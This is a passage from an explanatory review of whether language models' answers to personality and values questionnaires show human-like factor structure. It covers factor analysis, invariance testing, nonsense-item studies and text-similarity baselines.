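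Persona prompting makes it harder to pass the test by giving flattering answers. If the model has to answer as a reserved person who dislikes company, its extraversion estimate should fall well below 3 while the bias stays near 0. The estimate would not move if the model always gave the flattering answer. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues found that only GPT-4's answers under personas showed any separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and only to a limited extent.

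## Do model answers fall into the expected factors?

Factor analysis examines the correlations among all of a questionnaire's items, whereas reversed items test whether opposite statements get opposite ratings. On a Big Five questionnaire, answers about parties should correlate with answers about talkativeness, and neither should correlate much with answers about tidiness. If a model's answers group in this way, the model may be using the constructs the questionnaire was designed to measure. Early studies found no such grouping, while some results from 2026 come much closer to it. How much either result tells us about comprehension depends largely on what made the answers vary.

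### From correlations to factors

The starting point is a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. Correlating every pair of columns in a 60-item questionnaire gives 1,770 correlations, and exploratory factor analysis looks for a few dimensions that could account for them. It makes no assumption about which items belong together. With five factors, the equation for the answer to item $i$ becomes

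$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_{i1}\xi_1 + \dots + \lambda_{i5}\xi_5 + \varepsilon_i$$

If the items and factors are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between the item and the factor. Its square is the share of the item's variance that the factor explains.

Researchers commonly keep only the factors that explain more variance than a single item does, which means an eigenvalue above 1. They then rotate the factors, changing the axes so that the loadings are easier to read while the factors explain the answers equally well. Ideally, each item then loads highly on one factor and near zero on the rest, which psychologists call simple structure. For a Big Five questionnaire, the loadings would form five blocks.

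Confirmatory factor analysis starts from the human result instead. The researcher specifies which items load on which factor, fixes the other loadings at zero, estimates the rest, and checks how closely the estimated model reproduces the observed covariances. The statistic $\chi^2$ measures the gap. If the specified model is right, $\chi^2$ averages about $df$, the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. The excess is the evidence of misfit:

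$$\delta = \max(\chi^2 - df,\ 0)$$

Two common fit indices put this excess on a readable scale:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\delta_M}{df_M\,(N-1)}}, \qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\delta_M}{\delta_0}$$

Here $M$ is the specified model, $N$ is the number of respondents, and $0$ is a baseline model in which no items correlate. RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the specified model removes. If the baseline has an excess of 2,000 and the five-factor model has 500, CFI is 0.75. The usual cutoffs are a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

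If the human factor model fits both groups, the researcher can test measurement invariance in stages. Configural invariance requires only that the same items load on the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a given difference in extraversion shifts each answer by the same amount in people and in models. Scalar invariance also requires equal baselines $\tau_i$. Suppose models rate "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" half a point lower than people with the same level of extraversion, because models don't go to parties. The item's loading could still be equal in both groups, but the models' average extraversion score would be too low. Comparing a model's average with a human norm therefore requires scalar invariance.

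### How much similarity does chance produce?

Researchers can also compare two sets of loadings directly. Tucker's congruence coefficient does this for one factor at a time. With human loadings $x_i$ and model loadings $y_i$,

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The coefficient $\phi$ runs from −1 to +1. By a common rule of thumb, 0.85 to 0.94 counts as fair similarity, and 0.95 or more means the factors are practically the same. $\phi$ does not depend on the overall size of the loadings, so if every model loading were half the human one, it would still be 1.

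The rule of thumb can mislead badly. In an invented example, the four extraversion items, reverse-scored where necessary, have human loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and model loadings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The item that loads highest for humans therefore loads lowest for the model. The numerator is 0.40 + 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.40 = 1.64 and the denominator is 1.74, which gives $\phi$ = 0.94. This is the lowest value among the 24 possible orderings of the model's loadings, and the average is 0.97. When all the loadings are positive and of similar size, congruence is high even if the model's loadings rank the items differently from the human ones.

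A permutation null shows how much congruence to expect by chance. The researcher shuffles the model's loadings among the items many times, recomputes $\phi$ each time, and counts how often the shuffled loadings match the human ones at least as well as the real loadings do. Suppose a questionnaire has four extraversion and four neuroticism items. The human factor loads 0.7 on the extraversion items and 0 on the others. The model's factor also loads 0.7 on four items, three of them extraversion items, and 0 on the rest, so $\phi$ = 0.75. Of the 70 ways to choose four items out of eight, 17 match at least this well, so a $\phi$ of 0.75 or higher would occur by chance 24% of the time. Only one of the 70 gives a perfect match. If the researcher first picks the best-matching of several factors, or rotates the model's solution toward the human one, each shuffle has to include the same step, because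 both steps raise $\phi$ even for random loadings.

### Early tests with personas and repeated runs

Sühr and colleagues, who measured agree bias in 2023, also gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory. Without further instructions, the GPT models gave the same answer to most items on every run, even when sampling was more random, so the answers varied too little to correlate. To create variation, the researchers placed one of 100 short personas before the questions, for example a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga daily. They asked each item either in a new conversation or with the earlier items and answers still visible. In a third setting, they used no personas, fixed the answer to the first item, and let the model answer the other 59.

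No model produced five clean blocks in any setting. These are the results for personas with earlier answers visible:

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, five factors | RMSEA, five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit, which is another reason not to treat a high alpha as evidence of human-like structure. But people's answers miss the cutoffs too, though their fit figures come from a different Big Five questionnaire. A CFI below 0.95 is therefore not peculiar to language models, and the comparison with people matters more than the cutoff. When the researchers fitted one trait at a time, GPT-4's average CFI was 0.78 and the human figure was 0.79. GPT-4's answers fit about as well as people's within single traits, but worse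 when the analysis had to distinguish the traits from one another.

When the researchers also split each trait into its three subscales, the gap between people and GPT-4 looked much larger. CFI rose to 0.90 in people and fell to 0.55 in GPT-4. This comparison probably deserves little weight, because if the subscales are free to correlate, the one-factor model is a special case of the three-subscale model, and adding subscales can hardly worsen the fit. The fall suggests that there was a problem with the estimation or that the model kept the subscales uncorrelated.

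The sample was also small, with only 100 respondents, so each of the 1,770 correlations has a standard error of about 0.1. A random group of 100 people would have given a messier result than the large samples behind the human benchmark.

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) matched the sample sizes better, comparing 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One questionnaire was the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, including honesty-humility, with ten items each. The other was a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty and entitlement. The researchers drew a new temperature for each run instead of using personas. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

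Most of the planned analyses produced no usable result. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers had to leave it out. On the dark-trait scale, the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 shared too little variance across items to justify a factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the factor model used for humans fit human answers only moderately well (CFI = 0.75, RMSEA = 0.07). With GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, it produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and with GPT-4's, the estimation did not converge.

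Using exploratory factor analysis, Peereboom and colleagues found seven factors in people's answers, and these largely matched the theory. They also found seven in GPT-4's answers and five in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but most of the models' factors mixed items from unrelated traits. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, a pattern that a varying tendency to agree would produce. The researchers repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures and again found no sensible structure.

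The study also shows why total scores can be misleading. In people, honesty-humility correlated between −0.33 and −0.57 with the four dark traits. GPT-4's correlations were in the same direction but weaker, between −0.22 and −0.24, and could have come from the varying temperature rather than a common trait. GPT-4 usually scores high on honesty and low on dark traits, and extra randomness pulls both scores toward the middle of the scale. Runs at a higher temperature would then have lower honesty scores and higher dark scores.

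*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) examines the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In 470 people, the item loaded 0.60 on open-mindedness and at most 0.22 on the other four traits. In 100 runs of GPT-4, it loaded 0.25 on open-mindedness, 0.24 on neuroticism and −0.21 on conscientiousness. Open-mindedness explained 36% of the item's variance in people and 6% in GPT-4. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them in every run.

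The GPT-4 loadings are about what random numbers would give. In random data with 42 items and 100 respondents, the five largest eigenvalues average a little over 2, so a typical squared loading is about 2.2/42 ≈ 0.05 and a typical loading is about 0.23. This is a good reason not to use this item to measure GPT-4's open-mindedness from repeated runs, but it is almost no evidence about whether GPT-4 knows that inventiveness belongs to open-mindedness.

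Missing structure also appears outside personality questionnaires. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) compared six models with human respondents on the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which distinguishes four ways of using humour. The models' factor correlations had little in common with the human ones, and none of the models recovered the four styles. Subsamples of the human respondents agreed closely with one another, so sampling variation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between models and people.

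### Could the answers have formed factors at all?

In a one-factor model with independent noise, the covariance between two items is

$$\text{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j \,\text{Var}(\xi)$$

If the respondents don't differ in the trait, $\text{Var}(\xi)$ is zero and so is the covariance, however well each respondent understands the items. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every sadistic cruelty item in all 401 runs. These answers are useless for factor analysis because they don't vary, but a respondent who understood the items perfectly and wanted to deny being cruel would give the same answers.

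Repeated runs of one model mostly have this problem, since they differ by little more than sampling noise. Peereboom and colleagues, who treat each model as a population of respondents, acknowledge a version of this objection. They note that if a model is more like one individual, the analysis cannot work, because nobody can validate a questionnaire on one person. Treating different models as the respondents helps less than one might hope, because Zierahn and colleagues found little difference between models.

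Personas make a model's answers vary, but the variation comes from the prompt, and short descriptions may produce the wrong kind. A persona that mentions yoga and a marketing job contains little information about whether the person is tidy or anxious. The model has to fill in these traits, and if it does so separately for each item, the answers will not form a tidiness factor.

Poor fit can also mean that a questionnaire doesn't suit its respondents. The HEXACO-60 asks about fear of travelling in bad weather and about crying when other people cry. A model may understand both statements but have no sensible way to apply them to itself. Items about how language models behave have done better. They produced five factors, including deference, guardedness and verbosity, and all five reappeared in separate halves of the data. None of the five correlated above 0.50 in either direction with the same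 models' Big Five scores. So model answers can have a stable structure even when they lack the one found in human answers.

To judge comprehension, we need to know which of these explanations is right, because a model that misreads the items and a model that reads them correctly but always gives the same answers can both fail the test. The explanation hardly matters for measuring disposition. As Sühr and colleagues argue in the position paper, an item whose loadings don't carry over cannot measure a model's personality, whatever the reason.

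### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin here is a model that answers as a specific real person, given that person's answers to other surveys. Digital twins handle the variance problem better than short personas because real people differ in many ways at once and their own questionnaire answers are available for comparison. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from a dataset of 2,058 Americans and had four recent models fill in the 44-item Big Five Inventory for them. They tested seven input conditions, including one with only demographic facts and another with only the person's answers to a set of decision-making tasks. The richest condition also included all the available psychological measures.

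The researchers used network analysis instead of confirmatory factor analysis. Each item is a node, and the links are partial correlations, which measure the association between two items after accounting for all the others. An algorithm then looks for communities of closely linked items, which serve as factors. Configural invariance means that people and twins have the same communities. If an item was unstable or was grouped with the wrong trait, the researchers removed it, estimated the network again, and called the result partial invariance. They counted the test as failed if they had to remove more than half of a trait's items.

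Of the 28 combinations of model and condition, 15 reached configural invariance without removals, and all but one of the rest reached at least partial invariance:

| Model | Conditions with configural invariance (of 7) | Items removed in other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 7 | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | "Is depressed, blue"; "Can be moody"; "Prefers work that is routine" (reversed) |
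| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 3 | "Prefers work that is routine" (reversed) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1 | Varying sets, including reversed agreeableness and conscientiousness items, three forward-keyed extraversion items and, once, all of agreeableness |

Many of the removed items were reversed, but not all. In one condition, Qwen lost all the reversed agreeableness and conscientiousness items, the reversed item about routine work, and no forward-keyed items. In another, it lost only forward-keyed extraversion items, such as "Is full of energy". None of the four models lost the reversed extraversion and neuroticism items, such as "Tends to be quiet" and "Remains calm in tense situations". A general difficulty with reversed items would probably have affected those too. The reversed agreeableness and conscientiousness items describe quarrelling, rudeness, carelessness and disorganisation, so Qwen may have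 treated them partly as general faults.

None of the comparisons reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings in twins and people, often stronger in the twins. For Gemma's twins given only demographic facts, the largest difference was on "Prefers work that is routine", which was much more closely related to the other openness items than it is in people.

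The human benchmark was less clear-cut in a second dataset, with 702 people and a different 60-item Big Five questionnaire. The human answers did not form five distinct communities, because items from agreeableness, openness and neuroticism mixed. Nearly all the twins reached partial configural invariance after some items were removed. Two reversed openness items were the most frequent problem, and in one case all the agreeableness items had to be removed. Fewer than half of the items differed in their loadings, which Zhang and Ma count as partial metric invariance.

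These results don't directly contradict the earlier failures, because the models are newer, the prompts contain far more information, and the test is more lenient. Configural invariance here only requires the right items to cluster together, after some that don't are removed. The metric test is a poor check on response bias because the network loadings add up the absolute strengths of an item's links, so an item that moves in the wrong direction counts as much as one that moves in the right direction.

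Zhang and Ma chose the network method because twins vary less than real people, which they think would make a conventional test of scalar invariance fail almost automatically. This is somewhat too strong, because a factor model allows the spread of a trait to differ between groups. Reduced variation causes a failure only if it affects some items more than others. Scalar invariance remains untested for these twins, so comparisons of their average scores with human averages lack support.

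The five communities appeared even when Gemma's twins were given only demographic facts, which may be the most informative result about comprehension. Age, sex and similar details reveal little about personality, and these twins predicted people's actual answers worse than twins with richer input. The grouping can hardly have come from information about the individuals, so most of it must have come from the model. If Gemma made a twin sociable on one item, it tended to make the twin sociable on the other sociability items, and it kept this separate from how tidy or anxious the twin was. This is decent evidence that Gemma groups the items as the theory does, even when it predicts a person's answers poorly.

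The grouping of Gemma's answers is weaker evidence about how Gemma arrives at it, because memorisation or similar wording could also produce the same grouping. Even nonsense items can yield clean factors.

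## How meaningless items and word similarity can produce good factor structure

In 2017 Andrew Maul, a researcher in psychological measurement, gave people questionnaires that were deliberately impossible to interpret. The first took eight items about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai", as in "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are." The second consisted of Lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. The items in the third had no text at all, only a number and an answer scale. Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, give Maul's results:

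| Items | Cronbach's alpha | Common variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" in place of "intelligence" | 0.91 | 99%, by two correlated factors |
| Lorem ipsum | 0.96 | 92%, by one factor |
| No text | 0.96 | 98%, by one factor |

All three would look like good questionnaires by the usual standards. Gavagai scores also correlated 0.41 with scores on the original intelligence version, and 0.09 with agreeableness and openness, so the scale had the beginnings of a nomological network. Maul concluded that researchers should treat such results "more as a default expectation for survey response data" than as evidence of validity. People's answers can form a clean factor even when there is nothing to understand, so a clean factor in a language model's answers cannot by itself show that the model understood the items.

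### Why answers to nonsense items go together

Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, agreed with much of Maul's advice but doubted that the experiments discredit factor analysis. The gavagai items may not measure nothing, they argued, because each respondent can take "gavagai" to mean some trait and then answer consistently about that trait. The items are also interchangeable, and in the third experiment they are identical. Someone could pick an answer at random for the first item and repeat it for the rest. If $c_i$ is the answer that respondent $i$ settles on, then

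$$X_{ij} = c_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

which is a one-factor model in which every loading is 1. When all pairs of items have the same correlation $r$, alpha for $k$ items is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

so eight Lorem ipsum items reach 0.96 if each pair correlates 0.75. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called this kind of scale a "bloated specific", meaning that it asks one question many times. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have found it much more damaging if items drawn at random from different real questionnaires had behaved this well. They thought this unlikely, because people give different answers to items with different content.

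Arias et al. tested the idea of private meanings by repeating the gavagai experiment with 610 people and asking them afterwards whether they had given the word a meaning. Of these, 81.3% had:

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Alpha | Correlation with the intelligence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
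| None | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Most respondents therefore understood the items well enough to answer a question about whether some attribute can change, and they supplied the missing noun themselves. In the full sample, the items split into two factors, one for statements that gavagai can change and one for statements that it can't. This split came from the people who had given the word no meaning, one of whom wrote "I responded all yes". Among those who had given it a meaning, the items formed a single factor, so the reversed items made it possible to detect the group without an interpretation.

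A language model could also fill in a meaning for an unfamiliar term. A high alpha would then show that the model had followed the rest of the sentence, but not that it understood the construct the term names.

### How a mixture of response styles imitates a factor

Respondents have a much harder time filling in a meaning when every word is invented. In their second study, Arias et al. asked 548 people how accurately seven fake adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. The fake adjectives had an alpha of 0.89, and a one-factor model fit them almost perfectly (CFI = 0.99, RMSEA = 0.02). Seven real extraversion adjectives, such as "talkative" and "bold", had an alpha of 0.91 but a much worse fit (CFI = 0.85, RMSEA = 0.15). A researcher who went by fit alone would keep the fake adjectives and revise the real ones. However, factor analysis doesn't find a factor in every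 set of items. The same people rated seven meaningful statements that an earlier researcher had chosen to be unrelated to one another, and those formed no factor.

The good fit of the fake adjectives could come from a mixture of response styles. Suppose that respondents fall into a few classes, that everyone in class $c$ has the same mean answer $\mu_c$ to every item, and that answers within a class are otherwise independent. Then for any two items

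$$\text{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = \text{Var}(\mu_c)$$

All pairs of items have the same covariance, as in a one-factor model with equal loadings. For example, suppose half the respondents answer 1 to everything and the other half choose at random from 1 to 5. The two groups have means of 1 and 3, so the covariance between any two items is 1. Each item has a variance of 2, half from the difference between the groups and half from the random answers. Every pair of items therefore correlates 0.5, and seven items have an alpha of 0.875. A one-factor model fits perfectly, even though the respondents don't differ on any trait.

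Factor analysis can't detect this, because it uses only the correlations. The full answers look nothing like a continuous trait. Half the respondents have a total of exactly 7, and the others scatter around 21, with few people in between. Latent class analysis works from the full answers. It assumes a small number of classes and estimates, for each class and item, how likely each answer is. Researchers can then compare it with the factor model using the Bayesian information criterion,

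$$\text{BIC} = q \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where $q$ is the number of estimated parameters, $n$ the number of respondents and $L$ the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower values are better, and the first term penalises models with many parameters.

The factor model fit the real extraversion adjectives better than the best class model did (BIC 10,063 versus 10,464). For the fake adjectives, a model with three classes fit better than the factor model (7,701 versus 8,749). About 41% of respondents mostly chose "Very inaccurate", 8% mostly chose the midpoint, and 51% gave answers that looked random but weren't, since they chose 2 far more often than 5. Arias et al. also checked whether each higher answer option indicated more of the supposed trait. This was true for the real adjective "bold" but not for the fake adjective "cethonit".

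The same comparison would be worth running on a panel of language models. In the study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues, five returned the same number for all 300 items, and the rest differed in how high or low they tended to answer, which is close to the kind of mixture that imitates a factor. But with persona prompting, finding classes would not be evidence against comprehension. If half the personas are outgoing and half are shy, the answers should fall into two classes even if the model understands every item. Reversed items would help separate the two explanations, because classes that differ in extraversion should swap places on them, while classes that only prefer different numbers should not.

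Response styles can plausibly explain one factor, or two if some items are reversed. They are a poor explanation for five factors that match five traits, because a preference for a particular number affects items about parties and items about chores in the same way. A model that doesn't comprehend the items can produce separate factors only if something else makes its answers differ by content, and the items' wording could do that.

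### Structure that is already in the wording

In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) proposed the semantic theory of survey response, which holds that the correlations among survey items follow largely from what the sentences mean, so a researcher could predict them before anyone answers. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly give the same rating to "Tomorrow is Tuesday". Similarly, someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job".

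They tested this with two fairly simple text algorithms. One compares words by the texts in which they occur, using several hundred thousand news and business articles, and the other relies on WordNet, a database of word meanings compiled by linguists. The team computed the similarity of every pair of items and checked how much of the variance in the human correlations these similarities explained:

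| Survey | Respondents | Text similarity alone | With knowledge of each item's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 | 53% | 68% |
| Several leadership theories and job attitudes | 981 | 47% | 87% |
| Big Five personality | 5,332 | 0.4% | Not given |

The article's summary gives the range as 60 to 86%, but text similarity alone fell below that range in two of the three workplace surveys. Knowing which scale an item belongs to is information from the questionnaire's design, not from the text. Some of the correlations' signs also came from outside the text. The algorithms rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, so on the leadership questionnaire the team used theory to decide which pairs should correlate negatively. This correctly identified 255 of the 264 negative correlations. However, the respondents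 answered in Norwegian while the algorithms processed English text, so the match can hardly depend on the exact words.

The failure on the personality questionnaire matters most here, since most studies of language models use such questionnaires. Arnulf and colleagues had expected it, because personality items are chosen to cover varied behaviour and avoid near-synonyms. Later results suggest that the algorithms also contributed to the failure.

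### Cosine similarity and reversed items

Newer methods convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is their cosine, which has the same formula as Tucker's congruence coefficient but uses the numbers in the embeddings instead of loadings.

For an invented example, let four numbers express how far a sentence describes the speaker, how far it concerns company, how far it concerns tidiness, and whether it describes more or less of the behaviour:

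- "Talk to a lot of different people at parties": (3, 3, 0, 1)
- "Don't talk a lot": (3, 3, 0, −1)
- "Get chores done right away": (3, 0, 3, 1)

The cosine between the two items about talking is 17/19 = 0.89, and the cosine between the party item and the chores item is 10/19 = 0.53. In people, answers to the first pair correlate negatively and answers to the second pair hardly correlate. The cosine reflects the topic that the talking items share but barely reflects their opposite meanings, because only one of the four numbers for each item encodes that difference.

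Multiplying the reversed item's embedding by −1 changes 0.89 to −0.89, as intended, but it also changes the cosine between "Don't talk a lot" and the chores item from 0.42 to −0.42. This creates an opposition between talking and tidiness that people's answers don't show.

Real embeddings have the same problem. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, give a cosine of 0.32 between "I am the life of the party" and "I make friends easily", and 0.35 between "I am the life of the party" and "I keep in the background". Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared the embeddings of 50 Big Five items with the answers of 874,434 people:

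| Pair of items | Mean cosine | Mean correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same keying | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Same trait, opposite keying | 0.58 | −0.34 |
| Different traits | 0.57 | 0.02 |

The embeddings represented opposites as unrelated. The similarities between items correlated 0.43 with the correlations among people's reverse-scored answers, but multiplying the reversed items' embeddings by −1 lowered this to 0.14.

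Yanitski and Westbury also used a model trained to recognise contradictions, which processes both items of a pair together and returns a value between −1 and +1. It gave "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" −1.00. Across all pairs, its values correlated 0.56 with the raw human correlations, compared with 0.46 for ordinary embeddings.

### Predicting correlations and loadings from text

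Hommel and Arslan trained an embedding model, SurveyBot3000, specifically to predict how people's answers correlate. They trained it first on about 570,000 sentence pairs, with negative targets for contradictory pairs, and then on item correlations from 29 public datasets. For the main test, they published its predictions for 246 items from a wide range of psychological scales before collecting answers. After exclusions, the sample was 387 people.

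SurveyBot3000's predicted item correlations correlated 0.59 with the observed ones, compared with 0.33 for the same embedding model before the special training. Predicted correlations between whole scales correlated 0.84 with the observed ones. The correlation was also 0.84 for predicted alphas, but that set included 200 scales made of randomly chosen items. For the 57 real scales alone, it was 0.64. Negative correlations remained difficult to predict. SurveyBot3000 predicted a positive correlation for 67% of item pairs, when only 59% were positive.

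SurveyBot3000 shows how much an algorithm can infer about human answers from the text of new items, but it does not isolate the effect of wording. Its training included tens of thousands of correlations from human data, so it had learned something about personality as well as about sentences. An embedding model without that training is better for measuring what wording alone contributes.

Yanitski and Westbury used text similarity to predict factor loadings. They ran a factor analysis on the cosines between the 50 items, as if these were correlations between answers, and compared the factors with the human ones. Congruence was 0.92 for openness, 0.84 for conscientiousness, 0.80 for neuroticism, 0.64 for extraversion and 0.52 for agreeableness. Text similarity comes fairly close to the human factors for the first three traits, though only openness reaches the conventional threshold for fair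 similarity. It mostly fails to separate extraversion from agreeableness, perhaps because English speakers describe sociability and warmth in similar words.

One of the text factors consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four different traits, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". The embeddings apparently grouped these items by their negative phrasing. Such grouping could also explain the factor of reverse-keyed items that Peereboom and colleagues found in GPT models' answers, without any variation in the tendency to agree.

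How well item text predicts factor structure depends on the questionnaire. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions* reports that embeddings recover the dimensions of a values questionnaire about as well as human data do. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* (2026) finds that text gives useful first estimates of loadings, but the estimates bunch together when items share vocabulary. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) uses item wording only to set starting assumptions for a confirmatory factor analysis, then revises those assumptions using people's answers.

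### Matching words or reading meaning?

When a language model's answers show the same factors as people's answers, the model may be grouping items by their wording, much as an embedding does, or working out what each item implies about a person. These explanations are harder to tell apart under the semantic theory, in which people also answer largely based on what the sentences mean. For example, someone who likes their job and therefore rejects an item about quitting has understood two sentences and seen that they are connected. If human structure arises this way, a model that recovers it from text may be doing part of what human respondents do.

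Word similarity is a weaker objection to comprehension on personality questionnaires than it seems from the figures for leadership surveys. The crude measures of similarity, which clearly lack comprehension, explained almost nothing about personality items in 2014. The measures that work better also more plausibly process meaning. For example, a system that recognises that being the life of the party contradicts not talking much has some of what it takes to understand extraversion.

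The objection is still serious for some traits. If an ordinary embedding reaches a congruence of 0.92 on openness, a clean openness factor from a language model adds little evidence of comprehension. A clean separation of extraversion from agreeableness is more informative, because the embedding mostly failed to separate them. Zhang and Ma found that separation in Gemma's answers for digital twins, even when the twins had only demographic facts. This suggests that Gemma uses more than the similarity the embedding captures. However, the two studies used different questionnaires and methods, and Gemma could have learned the published grouping of items.

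A stronger test would use relations that the wording does not imply. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study by Kojima and colleagues of 145 psychiatric symptom items. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the item texts, and the two probably occur together for bodily reasons. A model that put them on the same factor would need some knowledge of which symptoms occur together, even if that knowledge came from medical writing.

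### Testing models against a baseline

The factor structure in a model's answers is evidence of comprehension only if it is closer to the human structure than the one a text-similarity baseline produces from the same items. It must also disappear, or change in a sensible way, when the items lose their meaning. The comparison with the baseline must use the same number of factors, rotation and measure of fit for both.

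A similar comparison works for item correlations. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, text similarity correlates 0.46 with the human item correlations. Suppose it correlates 0.70 with the item correlations in a language model's answers. If wording were the only link between the model's answers and people's, the two sets of item correlations should correlate at about 0.70 × 0.46 = 0.32. A correlation of 0.60 would mean that the model's answers reflect something in human answers that this measure of similarity misses. Because the 1,225 pairs come from only 50 items, the uncertainty has to be estimated by resampling items rather than pairs.

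*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses the text of 1,324 items to predict how each relates to the main dimension in 50 models' answers, representing each item as a weighted average of its word vectors. A baseline of this kind is weak because an average ignores word order, so a model could outperform it by using ordinary grammar.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small with a sentence-similarity baseline on two surveys, one about automated cars and one about light electric vehicles. The models received 20, 50 or 80% of a real person's answers and predicted the rest. The baseline turned each possible answer into a sentence and chose the one whose embedding was most similar to that of an answer the person had already given.

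All three models beat the baseline on the survey about automated cars. Their advantage was smaller on the other survey, and it disappeared when only 20% of the answers were known. The models' predictions generally reproduced the human factor structure when at least half the answers were known. With 20% known, the factor analysis converged only for Mistral. It never converged for the baseline.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may have relied on general word similarity when they had little other information. That is possible, but equal accuracy doesn't establish that the models and the baseline work in the same way. They could have made different mistakes, and comparing their errors item by item would help show whether they did. The data from the first survey are public and those from the second are not, so some of the models' larger advantage on the first may come from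 having memorized the data. Language models have also beaten similarity baselines at predicting how whole scales relate to each other, but that is a different task from answering the items.

No study appears to have given language models a nonsense questionnaire like Maul's as a control. The nearest work, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), tested models on invented words outside questionnaires. The models showed little of the sensitivity to word parts that shapes how people process such words, so human results with nonsense items may be a poor guide to how models would answer them.

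Meyer and colleagues' response model predicts that a panel of language models with different response biases will produce one strong factor on items without content, much as Maul's respondents did. Only bias and noise are left to determine the answers. With personas, by contrast, five separate factors on nonsense items would be alarming, because nothing in the items could indicate which trait was being measured. The test should use balanced sentence frames as well as invented words, since a model can supply a meaning for "gavagai", as people did. It should also let the model decline to answer, because a person who understands the question "Are you cethonit?" would normally ask what the word means, and a model forced to choose a number cannot do that.

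## Do model answers reproduce the relations that theory predicts between constructs?

Another test of comprehension uses Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, the set of relations that theory predicts between constructs. For example, anxious people should report more stress and less resilience, and managers may feel more engaged in their work than the people they manage. These relations don't appear in any single item, so a respondent who reacts only to the wording of each item has no obvious way to produce them. Researchers can correlate the scale scores from a model's answers and compare the correlations with theoretical predictions or with human data. Zhang and Ma, following the psychologist Embretson, call this pattern of relations nomothetic span and distinguish it from the processes behind the answers.

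### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values makes an unusually precise prediction. It places 19 values on a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. One axis runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-enhancement to concern for others. Someone who prizes independence should also like novelty and care less about conformity. In an idealised version, the correlation between two values depends only on the angle between them:

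$$r_{ij} = \cos(\phi_i - \phi_j)$$

Neighbouring values then correlate strongly, values a quarter of the circle apart don't correlate, and opposite values correlate negatively. Human correlations are much weaker, but samples from many countries show the same order.

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each of several prompts. Each item describes a person, as in "It is important to him/her to have a good time", and respondents rate how similar they are to that person. The researchers turned the correlations among the 19 values into a flat map that places correlated values close together. They aligned this map with one made from the answers of 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between matching points, so a perfect match would score 0.

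| What the prompt told the model about the respondent | Misfit to the human map, across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A short persona that a model had written | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value the person holds | 0.10–0.23 |

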